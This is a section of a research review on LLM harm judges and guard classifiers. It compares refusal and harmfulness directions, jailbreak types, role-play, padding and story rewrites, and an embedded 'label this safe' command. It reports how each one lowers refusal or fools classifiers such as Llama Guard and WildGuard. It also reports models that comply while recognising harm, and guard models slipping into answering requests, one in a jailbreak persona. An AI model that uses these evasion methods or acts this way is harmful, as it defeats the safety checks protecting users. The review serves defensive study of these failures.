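Harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused show whether the clusters follow harm or refusal. At the end of the instruction, the clusters followed harm, since accepted harmful requests mostly lay nearer the harmful centre and refused harmless ones nearer the harmless centre. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed and the clusters followed whether the model refused.

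Steering along either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, steering at the best layer produced refusal rates of 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models. Because both directions can produce the same output, this result cannot show whether they do different things.

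Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which harmfulness and refusal should produce opposite outputs. After each instruction, they added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless instruction, the right answer is "No", which could also begin a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it unchanged. With harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

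This is good evidence that the directions have different effects, but the researchers applied them to different sets of tokens. The refusal direction had almost no effect when they applied it only to the instruction, so they applied it to every input token, including the template. They applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. They also had to reword the question for some models, which otherwise answered the instruction instead.

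The added question turns the generator into a prompted judge, so the experiment applies directly to harm judges. The judge's verdict followed the harmfulness signal more than the refusal signal. The refusal signal still had some influence, because subtracting the refusal direction from harmless instructions also tended to produce "Certainly". The refusal direction may simply favour negative replies over agreeable ones. If so, the words a prompted judge has to use for its verdicts could affect how easily framing shifts those verdicts.

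Models also seem to represent different kinds of harm differently. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. Subtracting a category's own harmfulness direction made the model classify every tested request in that category as harmless, but subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32%. A probe trained on a few kinds of harm may therefore miss others.

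### Which signal a jailbreak lowers

Zhao and colleagues scored three kinds of jailbreak on both harmfulness and refusal. Adversarial suffixes are strings of mostly meaningless text that a search program finds and attaches to a request. Templates insert the request into a prepared prompt, often with a persona. Persuasive prompts rewrite the request as an argument for answering it. Suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Some persuasive prompts pushed the harmfulness score below zero too, so the model represented them as harmless.

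A further experiment separated the signals by training instead of prompting. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores for those requests hardly changed. Training can evidently make a model comply with harmful requests without much changing how it represents harm.

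### Latent Guard compared with Llama Guard 3

If the harmfulness signal is often still present when refusal fails, a judge could read it directly. Zhao and colleagues built a very simple probe to do this, called Latent Guard, from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It averages the difference in cosine similarity over all layers at the end of the instruction and flags the request if the average is positive.

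They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a trained classifier, on prompts that had already got past each generator's refusals. They added harmless requests that the generator had wrongly refused and plainly worded harmful requests that it had accepted. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each judge labelled correctly.

| Generator | Judge | Suffix | Persuasion | Template | Refused harmless | Accepted plain harmful |
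| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |

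Suffixes barely affected either judge, presumably because the harmful request is still there in plain words. Llama Guard missed between 82% and 100% of the persuasive prompts. As a second layer behind Llama 2, it would have added no protection against the ones that succeeded.

The results for templates are less consistent. Latent Guard caught every templated prompt on the two Llama models but only 53.5% on Qwen2, where Llama Guard caught 91.4%. So the harmfulness signal does not persist under every template in every model.

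The persuasion figures probably overstate how badly both judges did, because the rewrites can change what the user is asking for. In one of the paper's examples, a request for a plan to break into a government database becomes a request to discuss a hypothetical breach and ways to prevent it. A judge that labels the second request harmless may be right. Zhao and colleagues also detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, so they counted any reply without one as acceptance, even if it contained nothing harmful.

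Each set contains only prompts that succeeded against one generator, so the percentages do not apply to persuasive prompts in general. This selection probably makes the test harder for Latent Guard, which reads the activations of the same model that the prompts succeeded against. All three generators are old and small.

My main doubt about Latent Guard is how it handles ordinary conversations. On ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, the version built on Llama 2 wrongly flagged 64.7% of the harmless items, compared with 7.4% for Llama Guard. Its high catch rates in the table may therefore be partly due to a tendency to flag unfamiliar text. The Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions flagged fewer harmless items (19.9% and 16.5%) but caught only about a third of the harmful ones.

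On another public dataset, from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught 20.0% to 50.9% of harmful items, depending on the category. Adding a few examples from that dataset raised the range to 83.3% to 94.7%. The signal was apparently available, but the method had not located it well using the original 200 examples. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with Llama Guard may be unfair to their method, because Llama Guard was trained on a much larger and more varied dataset.

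### Role-play on matched requests

Role-play is a better test of whether the signal survives framing, because the harmful request can stay word for word the same. Chowdhury and colleagues, whose work on the parts of a role-play prompt was discussed earlier, also took measurements inside the models. For each harmful request, they wrote a benign counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output, but no harmful goal. They then ran both requests with and without role-play. Matching the pairs reduces the chance that a measured difference reflects the topic or the format.

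They call the difference between the average harmful and the average benign state a contrast. Let r be the contrast without role-play and δ the contrast with it. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

where the dot is the ordinary product of two vectors. A score of 1 means that the contrast is as strong along its original direction as it was without role-play, and 0 means that nothing is left along that direction. The score equals the relative length of the new contrast multiplied by its cosine similarity with the old one. A contrast that shrinks to 30% of its length and turns until the cosine is 0.5 scores 0.15.

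The researchers call the score harmfulness retention when it is measured at the tokens of the request, and refusal transfer when it is measured at the template tokens that open the model's reply. High retention with low transfer means that the contrast is still there when the model processes the request but is mostly gone by the time it starts to answer.

They found this in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model they tested. They gave it 520 harmful requests, first plainly and then as part of a simulated security exercise, and harmful compliance rose from 2.5% to 34.2%. For the requests that went from refusal to harmful compliance, retention was 0.741 and transfer was 0.067. For those the model still refused, retention was similar at 0.784, but transfer was higher at 0.174.

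In three of the smaller models, when role-play reversed a refusal on one benchmark, retention in the later layers was between 0.75 and 0.80 and transfer was between 0.09 and 0.14. When the refusal held, transfer was between 0.26 and 0.30. The gap remained when the researchers used a common reference for both groups and left out role-play templates with very few surviving refusals. Program-generated prompts showed the same pattern, so the pattern does not depend on the four hand-written templates.

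Chowdhury and colleagues point out, however, that the model's architecture guarantees part of this high retention. A token's state cannot depend on later text, so rules placed after the request cannot change the request's states. A persona or scenario placed before the request can change them, and retention stayed fairly high in those cases too.

Retention also compares averages, while a judge has to classify individual requests. Suppose a probe scores requests for harm, with a cut-off at 0, and that without role-play harmful requests average +5 and benign ones −5. If role-play moves the averages to −2 and −10, the contrast shrinks only from 10 to 8, so retention is 0.8, but the probe would now classify the typical harmful request as benign. The study did not test whether a classifier could recover the harm label from these states.

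To test for a causal effect, the researchers added the missing part of the contrast, r − δ, back to the states at the start of the reply. They tried this "repair" on the four smaller models but not on the 70B model. With the best layer and strength, Llama-3.1-8B again refused 100% of the requests under all four templates. Results varied on the other models. On Qwen3-14B, for example, a repair raised refusal by 99.2 percentage points for the security exercise but only 0.2 for a military briefing. In the opposite test, removing the original contrast from plain harmful requests stopped up to 96.8% of refusals.

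The repairs show that the states at the start of the reply can control refusal. However, these tests were exploratory, because the researchers computed and tested each repair on the same requests. The repairs may also work partly by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. A related edit, which reversed the average effect of adding a scenario, raised refusal of benign requests by 33.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 87.4 points in Gemma-2-9B.

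A small experiment from the same study complicates the idea that the model recognises the harm and only fails to act on it. On a panel of 32 requests, Llama-3.1-8B refused every time when the scenario asked for instructions to carry out an activity, but gave harmful help in 53.1% to 81.2% of cases when it asked for an analysis or assessment of the same activity. An analysis is a different and often legitimate product, so part of the compliance may come from a change in what the request appears to be, as with Buskila's exam framing.

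### When the reasoning admits the risk

In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) report that models that write out their reasoning before answering can, under role-play, identify a safety risk in that reasoning and then comply anyway. Malicious personas increased unsafe compliance, and benign personas improved safety. The researchers classified the reasoning using a psychological theory of how people excuse their own wrongdoing. The most common pattern was moral justification, in which the text presents the harmful act as serving a worthy end.

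This fits the conflict account well, since the model mentions the risk in its written reasoning and still answers in its role. A separate judge could also read that reasoning, which is ordinary text. But mentioning a risk is weaker evidence than an accurate verdict, because models may mention risks in harmless cases too. The written reasoning also may not determine the answer. Qin and colleagues propose a defence that prompts the model to examine itself, and they report that it reduces successful attacks while keeping the model in its role.

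Reasoning alone does not seem to give much protection. Chowdhury and colleagues found that switching on Qwen3-14B's reasoning mode changed its rate of compliance with harmful role-play requests from 97.4% to 91.1% on one benchmark and from 87.5% to 87.9% on the other.

### Joining the signals inside the generator

A separate judge is one way to use a harmfulness signal that the generator does not act on. Developers could instead train the generator to refuse whenever the signal is present. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *HARC* after measuring how three attacks affect Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

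The attacks affected the two signals differently. A persona prompt lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal high. Having another model repeatedly rewrite the request lowered the harmfulness signal but not the refusal signal. Disguising the request as a coding task lowered both, so the request looked much like a benign prompt. In the rewriting attack, the model complied while the refusal signal was active, which is hard to reconcile with the simple view that this signal determines whether the model refuses.

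Chua and colleagues also measured both signals while the model was writing its answer. For persona prompts and rewritten requests, the signals became strong again once the harmful answer was under way. With the coding disguise, they recovered only weakly. The plotted scores come from the token where the signal peaked for each type of attack, so they show the signal at its strongest. Even so, the result suggests that harm is often easier to detect in the answer than in the request.

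Their training method rewards the model for activating both signals together. Let h and f be the cosine similarities of the model's states to the harmfulness and refusal directions. On a harmful request, the coupling loss is

max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − f)

where m is a target level. The loss is zero only if both signals reach the target. On a harmless request it is max(0, h) + max(0, f), which is zero only if neither signal is positive. The method applies the same losses to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

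The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen. Refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% on Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% on Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left attack success rates higher, at 15.7% and 25.7%, and raised mistaken refusals to 23.9% and 33.9%. However, ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that preserves harmless answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of coupling.

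Coupling is therefore another way to weaken the conflict inside the generator, at least against attacks that do not adapt to it. Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the method, and someone with access to the weights could undo it with about 160 harmful training examples.

The method also needs a signal to amplify. Against the coding disguise, attack success fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. If the generator represents a request as benign, coupling has little to amplify, and a probe on the same activations would have the same problem.

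### Could recognise, or does recognise

If a model's internal harmfulness signal survives a jailbreak, the text still contains enough evidence for some network to distinguish it from harmless text. So not every jailbreak works by making the request look innocent. A particular judge may not use that evidence, though, and how far the finding applies to a judge depends on the type of judge.

This evidence applies most directly to a probe, because a probe reads the generator's own activations. Some developers already use probes in production classifiers. But a probe shares the generator's blind spots, and its threshold has to work across different framings. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour*, the 2026 paper on reworded prompts, states the pessimistic view in its title.

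The inversion experiment is encouraging for prompted judges, because asking a generator about harm made its reply depend mainly on the harmfulness signal. But the experiment used plain instructions, so it did not show what happens when the text before the question contains a role, an argument or a command about how to answer.

A trained classifier is a separate network with its own activations. It may have inherited a similar harmfulness signal from its base model, and the fine-tuning experiment suggests that such a signal can survive further training, but the classifier's final label may not depend on it. Llama Guard 3 missed all of the persuasive prompts that got past Llama 2, while a crude reading of Llama 2's internal states caught 41.6% of them. Llama Guard has no helpfulness objective, so competing objectives cannot easily explain that gap. Its training examples, its cut-off or its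 definition of harm are more likely causes.

Generalising from the attacks in these studies is also a problem, because their designers wanted to stop a generator from refusing, and a prompt can do that without hiding the harm. The harmfulness signal may have survived partly because nobody was trying to remove it. Once a judge uses that signal to decide what to block, attackers have a reason to remove it, and the persuasive and disguised prompts show that this is possible.

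## Experiments on classifiers trained only to label harm

Trained classifiers are mostly unaffected by commands in the text they are judging. However, several miss harmful answers that have been retold as a story or surrounded with refusals, and most do worse on requests that include a business or research purpose. The experiments suggest that these failures come from what each classifier learned to associate with harmless text, and none of them requires a conflict between helpfulness and refusal. Some of the apparent failures are disagreements about what counts as harmful.

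### Commands, styles and padding on the same answers

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, separated these influences by changing one fixed set of answers in different ways. They tested four trained classifiers: the judge from the HarmBench benchmark (a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B), Google's ShieldGemma 9B, Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard. The set contained 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for which three people had labelled each answer.

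The researchers altered the answers while keeping the harmful content in place. They first had another language model rewrite every answer as a bullet list, a news report or a story. Human annotators who had not seen the original labels judged the rewrites and agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. For the remaining versions, the researchers left the answer as it was and added text to it. In one version, they told the judge that the response was safe and instructed it to label the response that way. In the others, they added long passages of harmless text, either after the answer or on both sides of it.

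Each cell in the table gives the false negative rate, then the false positive rate, both in percent.

| Version of the answer | HarmBench | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 12 / 22 | 50 / 10 | 4 / 12 | 2 / 12 |
| Bullet list | 14 / 16 | 48 / 10 | 2 / 12 | 2 / 10 |
| News report | 24 / 20 | 52 / 8 | 4 / 16 | 2 / 10 |
| Story | 36 / 14 | 70 / 4 | 2 / 18 | 12 / 6 |
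| Command to the judge | 12 / 14 | 50 / 8 | 6 / 12 | 2 / 12 |
| Padding after | 24 / 8 | 28 / 8 | 8 / 6 | 100 / 0 |
| Padding on both sides | 12 / 16 | 90 / 2 | 28 / 4 | 100 / 0 |

The command had almost no effect on missed harm. Llama Guard 3 missed one more harmful answer than before, and the other three classifiers missed the same number as before. This counts against the idea that trained classifiers fail mainly because they still follow instructions, as their base models did. The classifiers also did not treat the command as a warning sign, although a judge that weighs evidence properly should. They seem to have ignored it. But Eiras and colleagues tried only one wording, so the result shows resistance to a crude command and is little evidence of how the classifiers would handle a determined attacker.

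### A general judge that did respond to the command

In an appendix, Eiras and colleagues repeated the test on Selene Mini, an 8-billion-parameter model from Atla. Atla fine-tuned it for evaluation, but developers use it to grade text against whatever criteria they write in the prompt, so it works as a prompted judge when the subject is harm. It missed 6% of the harmful answers without the command and 90% with it.

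Selene apparently still distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones but reported its verdicts with the labels reversed. If it had simply obeyed the attacker's command and called everything safe, it would have had no false positives, but its false positive rate rose from 16% to 90%. The wording probably explains this. Selene's instructions told it to answer "yes" if the response was harmful, whereas the command treated "yes" and "safe" as the same verdict. If Selene adopted the command's meaning of "yes", its labels would be reversed. Switching them back gives an accuracy of 90%, nearly the same as the 89% it had without the command.

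That is still a serious failure for an operator who reads only the label. It fits the prediction that embedded instructions affect prompted judges more than trained classifiers, though the command seems to have changed how the judge reported its assessment more than the assessment itself. A clearer command might have produced a different pattern, and the result comes from only one general model.

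### Why a story can look safer

Retelling the answers as stories raised the false negative rate by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's judge, 20 for ShieldGemma and 10 for WildGuard. (The paper's text gives the WildGuard increase as 12 points, but 12% is its final rate in the table.) The three judges also flagged fewer harmless answers when these were retold as stories. So the story form lowered their estimate of harm for harmful and harmless answers alike, which is what would happen if most of the fiction in their training data was harmless.

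This is the study's best support for the view that the classifier uses framing as evidence. The rewrites contained no role to play or rules to follow, so leftover instruction following cannot easily explain the change. The result also suggests that removing helpfulness is not enough to make a judge immune to framing.

The sample is small, however. WildGuard missed five more harmful answers, and even if its verdict changed on no other harmful answers, a paired test would give a p-value of about 0.06. The increase of 12 for HarmBench's judge is much harder to attribute to chance. Llama Guard 3 moved slightly the other way, missing one fewer harmful answer and flagging three more harmless ones.

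Stories may also make the content less clear. In the paper's example, a plain list of methods becomes a passage full of metaphors, with much the same information. Annotators still called such rewrites harmful, but a classifier that relies on clear instructions would find fewer of them. HarmBench's judge also missed twice as many harmful answers when they were written in the style of a news report, which suggests that it depends on presentation in general, not only on signs of fiction.

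### Padding that was also a refusal

WildGuard had the highest overall accuracy on the original answers but labelled all 100 answers harmless when the researchers added padding. With padding on both sides, ShieldGemma missed 90% of the harmful answers and Llama Guard 3 missed 28%.

The padding, however, consisted of refusals followed by several paragraphs on why safety matters. Each padded response declined the request, gave a harmful answer anyway, and then declined again. The experiment therefore mixes the effect of extra length with the effect of refusal wording, which *When Refusal Looks Safe* had found to change verdicts by itself. WildGuard may be especially sensitive to refusal wording because, as Wang and colleagues note, it also reports whether a response is a refusal. A model that learns both tasks together could learn to treat refusal as a near substitute for harmlessness, since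 real refusals are nearly always harmless.

Length alone does not explain the results well. ShieldGemma missed fewer harmful answers when the padding came only at the end, 28% instead of 50%. HarmBench's judge missed 24% with padding at the end and 12% with padding on both sides. But when Eiras and colleagues used much longer padding, extending the text to at least 8,000 characters, the HarmBench judge's false negative rate reached 94%. A long passage of harmless text may outweigh the harmful part, or the judge may be less accurate at lengths that were rare in its training data. Testing equally long passages on an unrelated subject would help separate these explanations from the effect of refusal wording.

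Selene Mini was also vulnerable to padding, missing 42% of harmful answers that had refusals before and after them. Padding therefore separates trained classifiers from general judges less clearly than the command does.

The researchers edited finished answers themselves, so these figures don't measure success rates against a complete system. An attacker would have to control the generator or prompt it to write the extra text along with the harmful answer. Eiras and colleagues think prompting would probably work against some models, but they did not test it.

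### New requests with business and research purposes

Young tested ten open-weight guard models on requests, whereas the four judges above read answers. The models came from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, and included one community version of Llama Guard. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. (The paper's list of sources adds up to 1,545, but its counts by category add up to 1,445.) Many of the new prompts presented a request as part of a security audit, a thesis or market research.

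Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young concludes that it generalises best.

Harmless prompts distort this comparison because the public set has 500 of them and the new set has only ten. A judge that labelled every prompt harmless would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one without having generalised any worse. Comparing only the harmful prompts is fairer. Young does not report those scores separately, but they can be calculated from his totals with a small uncertainty. The table gives ranges because it is unclear how each judge did on the ten harmless new prompts.

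| Judge | Reported fall in accuracy (points) | Public harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 38.6 | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
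| Llama Guard 3 1B | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The fall for Qwen3Guard is real and very large, and WildGuard and the newer Granite Guardian also lost more than 30 points. But Llama Guard 3 8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its reported gap disappears. The older Granite Guardian was also consistent, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly flagged 25.7% of the harmless ones.

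### What counted as harmful

The labels in Young's study explain part of these results. Of the 800 public prompts labelled harmful, 700 came from jailbreak collections, and Young labelled every prompt from those collections harmful. A jailbreak prompt can describe a persona without restrictions but ask for nothing harmful. Blocking it may be sensible, but a classifier that looks for harmful content could reasonably call it harmless. This may be why Llama Guard 3 8B did so badly in Young's study, although it missed only 4% of the harmful answers in the experiment by Eiras and colleagues.

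It is also debatable whether several of the new prompts are harmful. One is a question about how ransomware encrypts files, for a cybersecurity thesis. Another, in a category that the study scores mostly as harmful, is about which household chemicals people should never mix. A third is from a bereaved customer who wants a late refund, which might break a shop's policy but hardly amounts to harm. Young reports high agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but they could have agreed on labels that a harm classifier should not use.

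Across all ten judges, the false negative rate was 87.3% for prompts with business framing and 73.8% for those with research framing, compared with 7.8% to 24.4% for the categories of plainly harmful requests from JailbreakBench. These results don't isolate the effect of framing, because the framed prompts also contain different and often milder requests. In one of the paper's illustrations, the plain prompt is a request for a script that hijacks computers, while the framed one is a question about how a vendor would get access to a database. Young did not test the same request with and without its stated purpose.

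The business category also has only 28 prompts, and the sole author wrote them expecting them to work. The results are good evidence that a classifier can score high on public prompts and low elsewhere, but weaker evidence about how much a professional purpose changes a verdict. For persuasive rewrites, the comparison of Llama Guard 3 with Latent Guard discussed earlier is more direct evidence, though those rewrites could also change the request.

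Young also found 291 prompts, mostly role-play jailbreaks and requests with a research purpose, that at least seven of the ten judges classified differently from their labels. If the labels are right, a second classifier would catch fewer of these than its average accuracy suggests. But some labels may be wrong, and in those cases the judges who agreed with each other were right.

### Classifiers that answered the request

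Two of these models sometimes replied to the prompt instead of giving a verdict, which Young calls "helpful mode". NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety 8B did this in 13.6% of its responses (roughly 200 of the 1,445 prompts) and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1% (roughly 160). Young found these cases by searching automatically for long, conversational output, then checked a sample by hand.

The examples vary in seriousness. Nemotron generated a reply in the persona from one jailbreak prompt, including a claim that it had no restrictions. It also generated a customer service conversation. Granite Guardian began a fake news article about coffee making people immortal, and in another case described how a bank might verify a transaction. The last two are harmless or nearly harmless, so the percentages count abandoned classifications, not harmful outputs. Young limited every output to 128 tokens, about 100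 words, which left little room for detailed instructions.

Prompt format could explain some of this behaviour. Guard models are usually trained on text in a template that marks it as material to judge. If the prompt is instead placed where a user's message to a chat model would go, an answer is the natural continuation. Young reports using a system prompt specific to each model, but the format may still have differed from the one used in training.

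Young tried seven templates on five of the models. Nemotron's accuracy stayed between 54.3% and 61.1%, and between 13% and 21% of its outputs contained no usable verdict. None of the templates solved the problem, including the one meant for Nemotron, which makes a simple formatting mistake less likely. But Young left Granite Guardian 3.2 out of this test. In his other results, it caught 49.9% of harmful prompts and let 12.5% through, so 37.6% apparently received neither verdict. This suggests that it had more trouble with format than "helpful mode" alone would produce, which is another reason to doubt that it generalises well.

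In deployment, software normally reads the guard's label and does not show the guard's text to the user. A guard that answers a request instead of labeling it is therefore more likely to leave the system without a label than to leak harmful content. The risk then depends on whether the operator blocks or passes unlabeled cases.

Even with these doubts, "helpful mode" is the clearest sign in these experiments that some trained classifiers still behave like chat models. Yet the four classifiers tested by Eiras and colleagues barely reacted to embedded commands. Young also tested three of those four, ShieldGemma 9B, Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard, and did not report "helpful mode" in any of them. How much instruction following remains may therefore depend on how each developer fine-tuned the model.

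### Rewording that should not matter

A harm classifier can also be unstable when nobody is trying to fool it. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma on ordinary paraphrases of a generator's answers. It measured the label flip rate, the share of answers with at least one paraphrase that received the opposite label.

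Paraphrasing an answer was far more likely to change a judge's verdict from unsafe to safe than the reverse. When a judge had originally rated an answer as clearly safe, paraphrasing changed the verdict for fewer than 1% of answers. When it had rated an answer as clearly unsafe, the verdict changed for between 35.7% and 75.0%, depending on the model.

An answer counts as flipped if any paraphrase changes its label, so the flip rate rises with the number of paraphrases tried. If each paraphrase had a 5% chance of changing the label, ten independent ones would produce at least one change about 40% of the time. The rate is a reasonable measure of the risk from someone who can keep trying, but it overstates how often a single paraphrase changes the label. Round results such as 75.00% and 60.00% also suggest that the "clearly unsafe" groups contained very few answers.

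A small language model wrote the paraphrases and also checked that they kept the original meaning, but some did not. One changes a statement about people returning to their national jurisdictions into a demand that they go back to their own country, which is considerably more hostile. If a judge gave those two sentences different scores, the difference was probably correct.

### Training for consistent verdicts

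The repair that Pinneri and Louizos propose is to train the judge to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. For each set, they calculate a target and minimise the average distance of the scores from it:

loss = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − target|

where pᵢ is the judge's probability that paraphrase i is safe. The method needs no new human labels, but the choice of target turns out to matter a great deal. With the mean as the target, the judges became very consistent partly by rating almost everything safer, and their accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. The median had a similar problem.

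Pinneri and Louizos therefore choose the target based on how the scores are distributed. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. Suppose five versions of an answer have safety scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90. The mean is 0.37, but the target is 0.12, so training pulls the two high scores down towards the others. If a few paraphrases look much less safe than the rest, the target is the 75th percentile, and training pulls their scores up. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th percentile.

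This method reduced the flip rate by about 58% on average. For example, the rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 27.9% to 9.1% for Granite Guardian 3.1 8B. Accuracy on the separate benchmark rose by one to three percentage points for five of the six models and fell very slightly for the sixth.

Some of the improvement may come from how flips were measured. The headline figure gives equal weight to the flip rates of the unsafe, ambiguous and safe groups, regardless of how many answers each group contains. An answer can also change groups when its score changes. Temperature scaling, a method that makes a model's scores more or less confident, never moves a score across the 50% cut-off, so it cannot change any verdict. Yet in the paper's results it reduced the flip rate in ShieldGemma's ambiguous group from 50% to 3%, which can only mean that the group now contained different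 answers.

The results on new styles were also mixed. After training, all six judges were less likely to change a "clearly unsafe" verdict when the answer appeared in Shakespearean, legal, melodramatic or pirate language. But three of them, including Llama Guard 3 8B and Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, became less stable in their verdicts on "clearly safe" answers.

Consistent judgments can also be wrong. If the judge misreads all but one version of a harmful answer, the method may teach it to misread that one too. The method could plausibly reduce the effect of storytelling found by Eiras and colleagues, since the storytelling rewrites kept the same human labels. It is less suitable for persuasion or stated purposes, which may change how likely a request is to be harmful. Pinneri and Louizos did not test it against deliberate attacks.

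### Words that stand in for intent

Developers usually respond to missed attacks by adding similar ones to the training data. This can teach the classifier a shortcut, such as flagging any text that contains a word common in attacks.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, studied this problem in prompt-injection detectors, which look for attempts to override a system's instructions. These detectors do a different job from harm judges, but developers train them in much the same way. The researchers compared ordinary harmless prompts with 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, and then removed those words. The table gives the percentage of prompts each detector wrongly flagged.

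| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with attack words | Same prompts, words removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison because they use the same prompts. Removing the words cut ProtectAI's false positives by 30 points, so the words clearly had a strong effect. For Lakera Guard, the cut was only 11 points, so most of the difference between its first two results must come from something else about the 113 prompts. Li and colleagues describe the removal test as causal evidence that surface wording drives the verdicts. That is fair for ProtectAI but too strong for Deepset, where removing the words made almost no difference.

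The same researchers tested generators trained to resist injected commands and found that the shortcut could also be a position in the prompt, not just a word. After training with one such method, Llama 3 refused 6% of harmless exam questions that came first in a prompt but 90% of those that came second, presumably because the attacks in the training data usually came last.

A judge with shortcuts like these can look robust to embedded instructions because it flags their usual wording. But it will block harmless text about the same subject and may miss a command phrased differently. Li and colleagues suggest adding harmless examples that closely resemble attacks, so that the wording no longer predicts the label. They have not yet measured how well this works.

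### Weighing a harmless reading against a harmful one

Another approach is to make the judge consider both a harmless and a harmful interpretation of a request before it decides. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, built such a judge, ARBITER, from Llama 3.1 8B. It writes a separate short case for each interpretation, compares the two, and gives a verdict along with the phrases that made the prompt unsafe. The base model wrote the reasoning examples for its own training, so the method does not depend on a larger model.

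Ordinary fine-tuning handles this format badly because it gives every token equal weight. The three pieces of reasoning can take up 88 tokens and the verdict only one or two, so a one-token verdict would account for about 1% of the loss from these two parts. ARBITER's training averages the loss within each part, then gives the verdict ten times the weight of the reasoning, which raises the verdict's share of the weight to about 91%.

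The main results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. The score is 100 only if both shares are 100%. Islam and colleagues trained separate versions on three datasets and tested each version on all three. The next table shows results on WildGuardMix, a dataset from WildGuard's developers that includes jailbreaks.

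| Training data | No reasoning, ordinary training | Two readings, ordinary training | One line of reasoning, weighted training | ARBITER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aegis 2.0 | 82.8 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 84.0 | 89.2 | 88.9 |
| ToxicChat | 70.3 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Considering two readings did not reliably help by itself, and with ordinary training it lowered the score on two of the three datasets. Weighted training accounts for much of ARBITER's advantage there. With weighted training, the second reading added about one point or less. The comparison lacks a version with weighted training and no reasoning, so its results don't show how much the reasoning contributes.

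The training data mattered more than the method. Switching ARBITER's training set from ToxicChat to WildGuardMix raised its score by 15 points, while switching from the simplest method to ARBITER raised the score by one to four points. Part of the benefit of WildGuardMix comes from testing on the same kind of data, and all three datasets contain some jailbreaks, so the comparison does not isolate the value of adversarial examples. It still suggests that a developer with a weak classifier should check the training examples before the architecture.

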